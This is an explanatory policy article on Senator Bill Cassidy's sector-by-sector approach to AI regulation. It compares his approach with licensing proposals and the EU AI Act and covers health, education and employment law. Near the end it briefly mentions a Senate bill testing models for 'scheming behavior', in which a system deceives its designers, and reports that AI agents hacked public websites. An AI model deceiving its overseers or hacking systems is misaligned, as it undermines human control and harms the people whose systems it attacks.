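# Bill Cassidy's case for regulating AI sector by sector

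## What Cassidy proposed in 2023 and why

On September 6, 2023, Senator Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, released a white paper on how Congress should approach artificial intelligence. He argued that the laws and agencies that already cover each use of AI should govern it, and that Congress should write new frameworks only where those fail. Cassidy is a gastroenterologist who treated liver disease in Baton Rouge before he went into politics, and he has been in the Senate since January 2015. When he released the paper, he was ranking member (the senior member of the minority party) of the Senate Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, known as the HELP Committee. He had held that position since January 2023 and became the committee's chair in January 2025.

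Cassidy has little time left to act on that view, because he leaves the Senate in January 2027. He came third in the Republican primary of May 16, 2026. *Cassidy loses shot at reelection as Louisiana Senate race heads to runoff* (Washington Examiner, 2026) attributes the loss to his 2021 vote to convict Donald Trump in an impeachment trial.

### Three ways to regulate AI

As of June 2025, Congress had passed no law establishing broad regulatory authority over the development or use of AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The debate has been over whether the country needs such a law and what it should look like. Most proposals follow one of three designs, which differ in how they would apply when, for example, a hospital buys software, built on a large AI model, that flags possible tumors in scans.

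Under sector-specific regulation, the laws and agencies for medicine govern AI software used in a hospital. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews drugs and medical devices, would judge the software as a device, while a school that used the same underlying model would be subject to education law. Horizontal regulation applies one law to AI in every field. The main example is the EU's AI Act, which sorts AI systems into risk categories and sets different requirements for each, so the hospital and the school would both be subject to the same statute. Under a licensing regime, developers need a public body's permission to build or release certain models, regardless of how a hospital later uses them. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the Senate for a licensing agency in May 2023, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, repeated the call a few days later, as Brookings'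 *The three challenges of AI regulation* recounts. A country can combine these designs, and several of the proposals do.

Cassidy's paper came out just as the Senate was starting to choose among approaches to regulating AI. In June 2023, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had published the SAFE Innovation Framework, a set of objectives for AI bills. He was about to convene forums with companies, researchers, unions and civil rights groups, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Senate HELP Committee Ranking Member Requests Stakeholder Feedback on AI* (2023). *Leader Schumer Holds Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum* (2023), by the law firm Mintz, describes a split over who should regulate AI. The split did not follow party lines. Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, wanted an independent oversight body, while Lina Khan, President Biden's choice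 to chair the Federal Trade Commission, thought existing agencies already had the competence.

### The order of steps

Cassidy wrote the Senate HELP Committee white paper *Exploring Congress' Framework for the Future of AI* as the committee's senior Republican, not on behalf of all its members. He starts by defining AI as computers or computer-powered machines "exhibiting human-like intelligent capabilities." He assembled this definition from two Oxford dictionary entries and a sentence by Marc Andreessen. Cassidy calls Andreessen a technologist, but Andreessen is also a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI companies. The definition is broad enough to cover both an image classifier in a radiology department and a chatbot that will discuss anything, and Cassidy's rule doesn't depend on the difference between them.

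Cassidy's argument rests on the premise that how AI functions, and the risks it creates, depend on how people use it. Regulation therefore starts with the context in which a system is used, such as picking drug candidates, grading essays or screening job applicants. The regulator for that context applies its existing framework, adapting it as needed. Congress may modernize that framework or create a new one "only if our current frameworks are unable to accommodate continually changing AI." The American Academy of Audiology took this as advice to hold back from a government-wide approach and to step in only when an agency's oversight falls short, which seems a fair reading.

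Under the rule, the FDA's framework for investigating new drugs can stand, because Cassidy considers it generally well suited to AI. He thinks the medical device framework may need targeted updates, because it was not designed with products that change over time in mind.

Cassidy does not rank modernizing an old framework above creating a new one. He also does not say who decides when a framework has become "unable to accommodate" AI, or by what test. These gaps matter because the order of his steps places the burden of proof on whoever wants new law, and the evidence they need (an agency that tried and failed) takes years to accumulate. If an agency never tries, there may be no clear failure to point to.

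### The software analogy

Cassidy's best-known argument compares AI to software. "There is no federal department of software, nor should there be," he writes, because agencies regulate software according to its use in power plants, airplanes or X-ray machines. In his view, AI is another enabling technology that the law should regulate at the point of use.

Adam Thierer had made nearly the same point that June in *The Most Important Principle for AI Regulation*, an essay that Cassidy cites. It was published by the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets. Thierer wrote that the United States never had a "Federal Computer Commission," yet nobody would say that computers operate without laws. He listed agencies that were already regulating AI. The FDA had been reviewing AI-enabled devices for years, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission had explained how discrimination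 law covers hiring algorithms. In February 2023 the highway safety regulator had used its recall powers to make Tesla update the self-driving software in more than 300,000 cars. Courts supplement the agencies by applying product liability and negligence law.

The analogy does establish that a technology can be subject to a good deal of law without having its own regulator. It also contains a practical argument, which Cassidy leaves mostly implicit, that whoever judges a system for reading X-rays should know something about X-rays.

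Cassidy's three examples favor his case, though. Government closely supervises power plants, airplanes and X-ray machines, often before anyone may switch them on, and that supervision extends to the software inside them. Word processors have no comparable regulator, and a chatbot that someone consults at home about chest pain looks more like a word processor, at least until a court or an agency decides otherwise.

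The Future of Life Institute (2023), a nonprofit that works on the risks of emerging technologies, disputed the analogy between AI and ordinary software in its reply to Cassidy. It argued that programmers can read the source code of ordinary software but often cannot explain why an AI system behaves as it does. They also cannot predict all of its abilities, it said, and have found unexpected ones in nearly every major general-purpose system. The Institute added that AI is less confined to particular functions than other software and continues to learn after release.

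The objection about learning after release was overstated, because the large language models on sale in 2023 mostly stayed fixed until their developers issued a new version, like other software. Opacity is a real difficulty, but it affects how a regulator should test a product more than which regulator should do it. An agency can test an opaque system by measuring its results, which is roughly what Thierer recommends when he argues for regulating outcomes instead of design.

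General-purpose AI is a harder problem for the sector approach. The Institute imagined one chatbot that a teacher uses to plan lessons and a health worker uses to evaluate symptoms. This raises the questions of whether the company that collects the information is bound by HIPAA, the medical privacy law, or FERPA, the student records law, and whether the developer is liable for a use it never designed for. The sector approach can partly answer them, because the law that applies can depend on who is using the chatbot. HIPAA binds health providers, insurers and their contractors, so a hospital that contracts for the chatbot to handle patient records brings the company under the law. A nurse who types symptoms into a consumer app probably does not bring the company under HIPAA.

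If the fault lies in the model itself, such as a tendency to state false things with confidence, it will appear in clinics, classrooms and personnel offices at about the same time. Each regulator can act against the use in its own sector, but none is responsible for the model. Generality alone does not defeat the comparison, since spreadsheets and operating systems also serve every sector and nobody licenses them. The comparison is weaker when a general-purpose model (one with many uses, which therefore belongs to no single sector) has abilities that its developer did not plan and that no sector regulator is looking for.

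Cassidy sees AI's risks as coming from how it is used. The Future of Life Institute replied that many of the risks of advanced AI come from what developers do before anyone has chosen a use. Still, the two sides agreed in part. The Institute agreed that uniform rules could miss important differences between fields. It would have left narrow systems, such as those that recommend treatments, to existing regulators, and wanted a central body only for advanced general-purpose systems. Cassidy also calls AI a "general-purpose technology," and in his questions on education he asked, without offering an answer, how foundation models "not designed with children or the classroom in mind" come into play.

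### Innovation, incumbents and the risk of new rules

Cassidy also predicts that a sweeping, one-size-fits-all approach "will not work" and will stifle innovation. He cites Thierer's R Street essay, which is advocacy and contains no measurements. Its main evidence is that the United States regulated the internet lightly and came to lead in it. That history fits the claim, but American companies also had a huge home market and plentiful capital, and Thierer does not try to separate these causes.

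The debate is less settled than Cassidy's sentence suggests. The Congressional Research Service reports the common worry that new rules would burden smaller firms and discourage experimentation. It also reports the counterargument that a comprehensive law would help innovation by reducing legal uncertainty and raising public trust, and notes that some analysts consider the choice between regulation and innovation a false dichotomy. Cassidy accepts part of this counterargument for medicine, writing that doctors and companies need a predictable framework with clear liability before they will adopt AI tools. Sector regulators can also stifle innovation. Thierer complains that the Federal Aviation Administration, an old agency applying its own framework to a new technology as Cassidy recommends, has been very slow to allow commercial drones.

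Cassidy also warns that "top-down, all-encompassing frameworks" risk entrenching today's leading companies and limiting the problems that later innovators could use AI to solve. He gives no source for this, but the mechanism is familiar. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If rules cost every developer $5 million, that is half the budget of a start-up with $10 million to spend, but 0.005 percent of the revenue of a company that takes in $100 billion. OpenAI and Microsoft, two of the companies with most to gain from such a barrier, were asking for licensing requirements in 2023. That is suggestive, but it does not prove much about motive, because sincere worry about the technology would have produced the same request.

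The argument also depends on details that Cassidy does not discuss. In testimony that Brookings quotes, Altman described an agency that would license only efforts "above a certain scale of capabilities," so a start-up below that threshold would not need a license. Sector rules also carry fixed costs. A small company that sells one model to hospitals, schools and employers has to learn three bodies of law, while a large company has lawyers to do that work. Whether regulation protects incumbents seems to depend more on its cost and thresholds than on how many agencies administer it.

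Cassidy's remaining reason is that Congress must be as mindful of the risks of changing the regulatory environment as of the risks from AI itself. The concern has some merit. Experts have not agreed on a definition of AI, as he points out, and a statute that fixes one too early may soon cover the wrong things. But leaving the law alone also has risks, and the two kinds of mistake may differ in size and in how easily they can be undone. A 2024 report from Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, conceded that AI regulation could be counterproductive but still concluded that governments "cannot wait until they have perfect and complete information." This reason also doesn't clearly favor sector rules, since rewriting the law on medical devices changes the regulatory environment too. The argument supports small, reversible changes, whether Congress makes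 them in sector-specific or general law.

### A request for comment

Cassidy made these proposals in a white paper, not a bill. It closes with several pages of questions on health care, education and labor, an email address for replies, and a deadline of September 22, sixteen days after its release. Cassidy hoped to learn from the answers how legislation might affect the creation and use of AI, according to the Academy of General Dentistry's *Senator Cassidy Releases White Paper and Request for Information On AI* (2023). He asks whether current discrimination laws, which do not mention AI, are sufficient for the workplace, and whether HIPAA is equipped to protect patients when clinics use AI. A "no" to either question would allow for new law under the last step of his own rule.

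He also asks who should be liable when an algorithm causes harm, and suggests the developer as one possibility. So the paper does not rule out duties on the companies that build models, though it argues strongly against starting with them.

Cassidy names no rival plan, possibly because Blumenthal and Hawley published their framework for a licensing body later the same week and the EU was still negotiating its AI Act. He cites a July 2023 hearing of the Judiciary subcommittee that the two senators led, but only to support a point about discrimination in employment.

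The more important omission is catastrophic risk, meaning very large-scale harm from advanced models. Cassidy refers once to "mission-critical risks" and does not explain the phrase. This is partly because his committee covers health, education and labor. But his conclusion is about how the whole Senate should regulate AI, and he bases it on fields that mostly have long-established laws and agencies, where one would expect existing law to work best.

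Several respondents wanted Cassidy to take a wider view. The National Health Law Program (NHeLP) urged Congress to consider all technology that helps make decisions, whether or not it counts as AI. Mathematica, a research firm, recommended managing risks upstream as well as auditing systems in use, and investing in research on how to build safety into future artificial general intelligence. Cassidy had welcomed AI that designs new medicines and asked the FDA to encourage it. The Future of Life Institute answered that similar advances could make it easier for malevolent people, who do not submit their work to the FDA, to produce dangerous pathogens.

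## Using existing law first in hospitals, schools and workplaces

### Designing drugs

Cassidy asks for the least change in drug discovery. A company that uses AI to design a molecule still has to test it in the laboratory, apply to FDA before giving it to people, and show in clinical trials that it is safe and effective. FDA judges the drug, however the company found it. Testing screens out poor candidates, so a model that proposes them mostly wastes its owner's money. FDA also had some experience with AI by the time Cassidy wrote. More than 100 drug applications in 2021 included AI components, according to the Senate HELP Committee white paper.

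Cassidy identifies a staffing gap at FDA. He wants Congress to help the agency recruit and keep people who know computer science and biostatistics. He also wants FDA to use AI in its own reviews.

Existing law fits less well when a model produces some of the evidence FDA relies on, for example by predicting which trial patients will probably have side effects. An error in that evidence can affect the approval decision. In January 2025 FDA proposed guidance for such cases, under which a company would define the question its model answers, assess how much depends on the answer, and provide correspondingly strong proof that the model is reliable. The draft does not cover drug discovery. FDA could propose this guidance without a new statute, consistent with Cassidy's rule of using existing law first.

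### Devices whose software changes

Medical device law is a worse match for AI. FDA reviews a product as it exists at one point in time, while the maker of an AI device may want to keep improving it with new data. The amount of review also varies, because Congress has exempted some medical software from the definition of a device and FDA chooses not to enforce its requirements for some of the rest.

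The FDA tried a pilot that would have certified software developers instead of their products. According to the white paper, the agency and others then acknowledged that Congress might need to update the decades-old framework. This is about as close as Cassidy comes to showing what a failed framework looks like.

Congress made one targeted fix to the law in December 2022, when it authorized predetermined change control plans. Each plan is approved with a medical device and lists changes the maker may later make without a new review. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan have three parts.

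Suppose a company sells software that flags lung tumors on CT scans.

1. The company describes the changes it expects to make, such as retraining the software on images from two new scanners.
2. It sets out how it will develop, test and release each change. It might promise to try every new version on scans kept out of training, and to release it only if it finds at least 95 percent of the tumors.
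3. It assesses what the changes could do to patients, including the chance that the software improves on new scanners and gets worse on old ones.
4. FDA reviews the plan together with the device.
5. The company later retrains the software and runs the promised tests. If the new version passes, the company can release it without applying again.

If the company wants the software to look for liver tumors too, it would need to go back to FDA, because the plan does not cover that change. Brown and Szewczyk (2025) note in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* that the guidance includes a flowchart and example scenarios to help makers tell when a change still needs a new submission.

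The plan lets FDA approve a test in advance instead of approving each result, which suits changes that a maker can foresee. Hospitals may therefore use a new version on patients before FDA has reviewed it, so it matters a good deal whether the scans in the test resemble those in the hospital.

Cassidy reported that FDA authorized 91 AI-enabled devices "in 2022 alone." His source dates from November 7, 2022, so the figure leaves out the last weeks of the year. Annual authorizations have since risen to 253 in 2024, according to FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, and 295 in 2025, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs. FDA's public list reached 1,614 entries in September 2026, though the agency cautions that the list is not comprehensive.

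FDA has clearly kept the applications moving, but it is harder to tell from a count whether it has examined them closely enough. FDA Law Blog found that 96 percent of the 1,247 devices on an earlier version of the list had come through the 510(k) pathway, in which a maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. IntuitionLabs cites an audit of 691 devices that found incomplete public reporting of study designs, sample sizes and patient outcomes.

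No device on FDA's *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* uses generative AI, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026). That may be partly because some makers haven't disclosed it. On an earlier version of the list, FDA encouraged makers to disclose such features in their public summaries so that it could identify products built on large language models in a future update. Still, the chatbots that people ask about their symptoms have mostly reached the public without FDA authorization.

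### The sepsis alert

Cassidy's example of failure is an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors must treat within hours. Epic, a large vendor of electronic health records, built a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis and warned staff when the score was high. Hospitals adopted it without FDA review. Cassidy writes that it "only accurately predicted the occurrence of sepsis seven percent of the time."

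That misstates the research. The white paper cites an editorial about a 2021 study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* by Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan. They examined 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. The model flagged 843 of those cases, or 33 percent, and missed the other 1,709. The seven percent refers to 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and whom clinicians had not given antibiotics in time, so an alert could have given staff information they had not already acted on.

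The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, and only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis. A nurse who gets seven false alarms for each true one may well start ignoring them.

FDA's authority over the alert depended on the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, which took certain decision-support software out of the definition of a medical device, as FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Broadly, the exemption covers software that gives a clinician recommendations along with enough of the reasoning to check them. In September 2022, fifteen months after the Michigan study, FDA issued guidance that treated sepsis alerts as devices. Cassidy describes this as "requiring" them to go through review, which is a little strong, because the guidance gives the agency's reading of the statute and does not bind anyone by itself.

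FDA revised the guidance twice in January 2026. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the change as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation." The new text drops a condition that exempt software must not support time-critical decisions, and lawyers and consultants disagree about the effect. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* concludes that clinicians can now use software in more ways without it counting as a device. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* disputes that time-critical software is now exempt, noting that FDA still treats it as a device in several of its own examples. CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, lists sepsis alerts among those examples.

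The examples probably settle the matter for sepsis alerts. The position is less clear for other urgent software, though Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) finds no fundamental deregulatory shift. Existing law did adapt, but hospitals were using the alert on patients well before FDA decided that the law covered it, and outside researchers found the fault.

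Software that an insurer uses to decide claims is not a medical device. Cassidy cites a report that one insurer used an algorithm to batch claims and then denied them by the thousands with a single click. He wants Congress to make sure AI does not deny patients needed care, but he doesn't say which agency should be responsible for this.

### Health records in a chatbot

Cassidy found a clearer gap in privacy law, and he has gone furthest in trying to fill it. HIPAA applies only to certain institutions, so the same information can gain or lose protection as it moves. The Petrie-Flom Center's *A New Bill Would Extend Health Privacy Law to Your Phone* explains that a pharmacy must protect a customer's list of prescriptions, but a discount app holding the same list need not. In 2023, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined the discount service GoodRx $1.5 million after it shared such data with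 Facebook and Google. The FTC could act because GoodRx had promised not to share the data, not because of HIPAA.

The gap matters more once patients can download their records and give them to an AI tool. At a HELP Committee hearing on March 5, 2026, Cassidy asked who would be liable for what the tool did with a record and who could profit from the data. He also asked Thomas Keane, the senior health technology official at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), whether the department could address the privacy risks under its current powers. Keane did not think HHS could regulate data once patients had agreed to release it, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers raise questions about security of health data shared with AI tools* (2026).

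This is close to a model of Cassidy's procedure, since the responsible agency told the responsible committee about a specific limit on its powers. Keane told another senator, Angela Alsobrooks, that HHS had enough authority to certify health software and manage the network through which providers exchange records, so he was not claiming that the department lacked power over health AI in general.

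Cassidy suggested a pop-up box warning users that a company could use their data for marketing unless they refused. He worried that companies could use one person's genetic data to deny coverage to that person's relatives, despite a law against it.

He had introduced a broader solution, the *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (2025), four months earlier. Under the bill, HHS would consult the FTC and write privacy, security and breach rules for companies outside HIPAA, with protections at least comparable to HIPAA's. The bill covers information that identifies a person and relates to that person's health, care or payment for care, even if no doctor or insurer ever held it. The rules would apply to companies that decide why and how to process such information, which would seem to include a chatbot company that invites users to upload their medical records.

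The bill originally included a requirement similar to the pop-up. A company receiving records through a patient's HIPAA right of access would have had to warn the patient beforehand that HIPAA would no longer protect the records, and get consent before selling them. Makers of devices that generate wellness data, such as step counts, would have had to give notice and let users opt out.

Cassidy rewrote much of the bill before the HELP Committee approved it, 22 to 0, on July 30, 2026. The new version drops the separate notices, according to Alston & Bird's *HIPRA Advances Out of Senate HELP Committee* (2026). Companies would instead need a person's written, revocable authorization to sell, license, transfer or market health information. They could not collect or keep more data than was reasonably necessary, or give it to a government body without a warrant or other legal compulsion. This is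 probably better for most users, since people tend to click through warnings.

The section on AI also became stronger. The first version would have required HHS to publish guidance on how much health data AI developers may use. The revised version would require binding regulations on data used to train, validate and run models, and a review of those regulations at least every three years.

The bill still leaves nearly all the detail to HHS and the FTC, which would have 18 months to write the rules. Gary Hsuanyu Liu, writing for the Petrie-Flom Center, expects the agencies to copy HIPAA closely because they will fear lawsuits, and so to give a fertility log and a step count the same protection. The last time HHS extended health privacy, with a 2024 rule on reproductive health records, a federal judge in Texas struck the rule down about a year later. Liu concedes that HHS would be on firmer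 legal ground this time, because Congress would have explicitly told it to write the rules. He also notes that individuals could not sue over violations and that stronger state laws would survive.

Cassidy formally reported the bill to the full Senate on August 4, 2026, according to the congressional record of the *Health Information Privacy Reform Act* (2026). The bill will lapse in early January 2027, when Cassidy leaves the Senate, unless both chambers pass it first.

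### Student data and AI lessons

On schools, Cassidy's paper and his bills deal with different problems. The paper's discussion of schools is mostly about teaching. He hopes that AI tutors can help children who lost ground during the pandemic and that software can take over some grading and lesson planning. He fears that students will let AI write their essays and never learn to think critically, and that they will learn plausible-sounding errors from AI models. He also mentions that New York City banned ChatGPT from school devices and networks. He names no existing law there that would deal with any of this, perhaps because states and school districts decide most of what happens in a classroom.

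For schools, the most relevant existing federal law is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act of 1974, or FERPA. It lets parents inspect their children's education records and generally requires schools to get consent before disclosing them. The Department of Education can withhold federal funds from schools that break the rules. Congress wrote the law for records kept in a school's files, but software companies now hold much student data.

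Cassidy introduced the *Learning Innovation and Family Empowerment with AI Act* (2025), or LIFE with AI Act, on October 28, 2025. It would keep FERPA's structure but broaden its definition of "education records" to include any data related to a student that a school holds, or that a company holds while acting for the school or in coordination with it. Schools would have to publish the privacy terms of a planned technology contract for at least two weeks before signing. They would also have to forbid using student photographs to train facial recognition systems without parental consent.

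Software companies would have to certify that they comply with student privacy law. If the Secretary of Education investigated a complaint and found a violation, the company would go on a public list for five years, or until it fixed the problem. The bill does not fine listed companies or stop schools from buying their products. A company in good standing with an approved private certification program would be presumed to comply with the privacy laws the program covers.

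Other parts of the bill are voluntary. Schools with especially good systems for notifying parents and collecting consent could earn a "Golden Seal of Excellence in Student Data Privacy." The department would write training guides for teachers and favor research proposals that bring AI into lessons without weakening critical thinking. That preference is the bill's main response to the worry that dominates the white paper. The bill sets no standard for the accuracy of an AI tutor's answers.

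The Senate HELP Committee's summary, *Learning Innovation and Family Empowerment (LIFE) with AI Act*, argues that student data and education technology have changed completely in the 51 years since FERPA was enacted. That is a good reason to modernize the statute, though most of the resulting provisions would apply equally to software without AI. The bill went to Cassidy's committee, which has advanced the health privacy bill but not this one.

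Cassidy also cosponsors the *Recommending Artificial Intelligence Standards in Education Act of 2025* (2025), or RAISE Act, which Senator Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, introduced on September 9, 2025. It would add a single phrase to federal education law to encourage states to set academic standards for AI and other emerging technologies. Cassidy said the bill "gives states the authority to develop their own AI curriculum," according to Ripon Advance's *Cassidy cosponsors bipartisan bill to encourage states to set AI educational standards* (2025). States already have that authority, because the sentence the bill amends lets them adopt standards in any subject they choose.

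### A hiring screen

Employment law looks well prepared for AI, at least on paper. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, enforced by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), prohibits employers from discriminating by race, color, religion, sex or national origin, whether or not they use software to do it. Most worries about AI concern disparate impact, meaning discrimination shown by a neutral practice's unequal effect on a protected group. This suits algorithms, which have no motives, because it doesn't require proof of intent.

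Suppose an employer uses a model to screen 100 men and 100 women, and it passes 60 of the men and 36 of the women. Under the four-fifths rule, which federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb, investigators divide the lower selection rate by the higher one:

36% ÷ 60% = 0.6

A result below 0.8 suggests a disparate impact. The model would have had to pass at least 48 women to reach that line.

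The ratio alone does not decide the case. If an employer screens ten men and ten women and passes five of the men and three of the women, the ratio is also 0.6, but the difference could easily be luck. If 60 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women passed, the ratio would be the same, but a gap that large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. The employer can still defend the screen by showing that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicants can answer that another method would serve the employer equally well and exclude fewer women.

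All of this can be done without understanding how the model works, but someone has to get the employer's numbers, and a rejected applicant usually sees only their own rejection. The EEOC can demand an employer's records when it investigates a charge, which is a large part of why the law is useful against a hiring algorithm.

The federal government gave up much of that work in 2025. In January the EEOC removed its guidance on AI in hiring from its website. In April President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritize enforcement of disparate-impact liability, and in September the EEOC moved to close pending charges based only on disparate impact. The liability itself remains in force despite Trump's order, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. Applicants can still file a charge, get a right-to-sue notice and go to court, but they must find a lawyer and sue before they can compel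 the employer to produce its selection rates.

Cassidy's rule has trouble when existing law covers AI but the responsible agency is unwilling to apply it. Title VII covers a hiring model without much strain, so his condition for new law is not met, yet the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) is unwilling to enforce it there. A new statute on AI in hiring might fare no better if Congress gave it to the same agency, although one that required employers to publish their selection rates would at least make applicants less dependent on the EEOC.

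By contrast, there is little federal law to enforce on workplace monitoring. Employers use software to log keystrokes, track eye movements and follow delivery drivers, and they may use the results to decide whom to promote or dismiss. Cassidy acknowledges in the white paper that federal law is "largely silent" on such surveillance and that courts permit it when an employer has a valid business purpose. By his reasoning, this is a strong candidate for new legislation. He notes that several states have restricted surveillance, particularly in rest and changing rooms, but he proposes no federal rule.

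## Licensing developers, or one law for every sector

Hospitals, schools and employers already have regulators, so Cassidy could ask whether those regulators' existing powers are enough. A company that trains a large model and offers it to everyone has no obvious regulator. The licensing regime that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley proposed would regulate that company directly, as the EU's AI Act does.

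Cassidy has publicly compared his approach with the EU's. Apart from that remark, the contrasts here come from comparing the texts.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Blumenthal and Hawley announced their framework on September 8, 2023. Blumenthal called it "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint" for AI protections, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). It is an outline for a bill and leaves several important terms undefined.

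The framework from the Office of Senator Blumenthal would require developers of "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models," such as GPT-4, to register with a new independent oversight body. Developers of models for high-risk situations, such as facial recognition, would also have to register. The framework would therefore cover a powerful model before anyone had chosen a use for it, and a much weaker model if its use were high-risk. Cassidy also considers use, but he would leave the weaker model to the agency that regulates its field.

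To get a license, a developer would need programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants and might share enforcement powers with state attorneys general. Strict conflict-of-interest rules for its staff would make the body harder for AI companies to capture.

The framework doesn't specify what the tests must show. As worded, a company could qualify by having a testing program, whatever the results, though an oversight body would presumably look at them. FDA's pilot for certifying software developers had a similar design. The Future of Life Institute, which supports licensing, told Cassidy that the pilot did not provide adequate review, because two products from the same developer can carry very different risks. The same criticism would apply to a license that covered a company instead of each of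 its models.

The framework proposes answers to questions about liability that Cassidy only raises. The oversight body could take action against AI companies whose models breach privacy, violate civil rights or cause other legally recognized harm, and the people harmed could sue. Congress would also clarify that Section 230, the 1996 law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not apply to AI. The framework does not explain how to divide liability between a model's developer and the company that deploys it.

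Developers would have to disclose essential information about a model's training data, accuracy, limitations and safety, and give independent researchers the data they need to evaluate it. The oversight body would run a public database of models and serious incidents. Users would have a right to know when they are interacting with AI. Companies that use AI for important decisions, such as hiring, would have to tell the people affected and offer human review.

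### From licenses to mandatory testing

The two senators' next proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, was much narrower. Hawley introduced it on September 29, 2025, with Blumenthal as a cosponsor. It would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. GPT-4, the example in the 2023 framework, would probably fall outside it, since the research group Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of the threshold.

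The Department of Energy would run a mandatory testing program for developers. They would have to hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) on request. A developer that refused could not release its system and would be fined at least $1 million for each day of violation.

The tests would estimate the likelihood of events such as loss of human control, attacks on critical infrastructure and "scheming behavior," in which a system deceives its designers or operators. The bill sets no passing score, however, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a system the day after receiving an alarming report.

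Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary of Energy would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on licensing. The program would also develop options for dealing with superintelligent AI, "including potential nationalization," and would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The bill puts off the decision on licensing until the government has test results, which brings the senators closer to Cassidy's caution about new frameworks than they were in 2023. The bill also drops the right to sue.

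Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September 2026, after AI agents had hacked public websites. "Industry-led evaluations are not enough," they wrote in a letter quoted in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). Senators in both parties expected no AI bill to move soon, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hawley then returned to liability with Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reports that their bill would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking.

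Other members of Congress have taken up the idea of a license. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). That makes it a closer successor to the 2023 framework than Hawley and Blumenthal's own bill. A bipartisan House draft, the SAFE AI Act, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Secretary of Commerce block a dangerous release, but most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect. The Trump administration has adopted release controls that the Center for American Progress calls "a de facto licensing regime."

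### The EU AI Act

The EU chose horizontal regulation, and its AI Act has applied in stages since February 2025. The Act has four broad tiers:

- **Banned practices** include social scoring and, in most cases, using AI to infer emotions at work or school.
- **High-risk systems** must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight and accuracy before they go on the market.
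- **Systems with transparency duties** include chatbots, whose makers must ensure that people know they are dealing with AI.
- **Other systems**, such as spam filters, face almost no new obligations.

The high-risk tier depends on how software is used, much as Cassidy's rule does. It includes software that grades students, screens job applicants or sets the price of health insurance. The EU treats a spam filter differently from a tumor detector, so "one-size-fits-all," Cassidy's phrase for the approach he opposes, would describe the Act poorly. But the Act holds tumor detectors and hiring software to the same general list of requirements, whereas Cassidy would leave tumor detectors to FDA and hiring software to employment law.

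Developers of general-purpose models have had separate duties since August 2025. They must keep technical documentation, tell companies that build on their models about the models' abilities and limits, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. For models that were already on the market, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the 2025 Senate bill. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce any systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But a developer does not need the Commission's permission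 to release a model, so the Act is not a licensing regime for general-purpose models.

In the EU, a medical device that uses AI, such as the software that flags lung tumors, can fall under two laws. Device law requires most diagnostic software to pass a review by a notified body, an independent organization that national authorities have approved to check products. Software that needs this review also counts as high-risk under the AI Act. The maker has to satisfy both laws, but one notified body can check compliance with both, and the maker can combine the paperwork.

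The EU has postponed the high-risk requirements, partly because the technical standards were late. It did so in 2026 through a set of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus on AI:

| Type of high-risk AI | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and education | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

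The amendments also moved machinery back toward sector law. AI in machines will follow the EU's machinery regulation, to which the Commission can add AI requirements, rather than the Act's high-risk requirements directly. Medical devices stayed under both the Act and device law, although the Commission had proposed a similar shift for them in December 2025, in a separate revision of device law.

In an April 2024 speech to the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, Cassidy suggested that the Act's reach across all sectors was "less than optimal," as McCarty (2024) worded it in *Cassidy sees risk of hurried US legislation for AI*. He also warned that some senators were keen to legislate without considering how little expertise Congress had, and that hasty legislation might create more problems than it solved.

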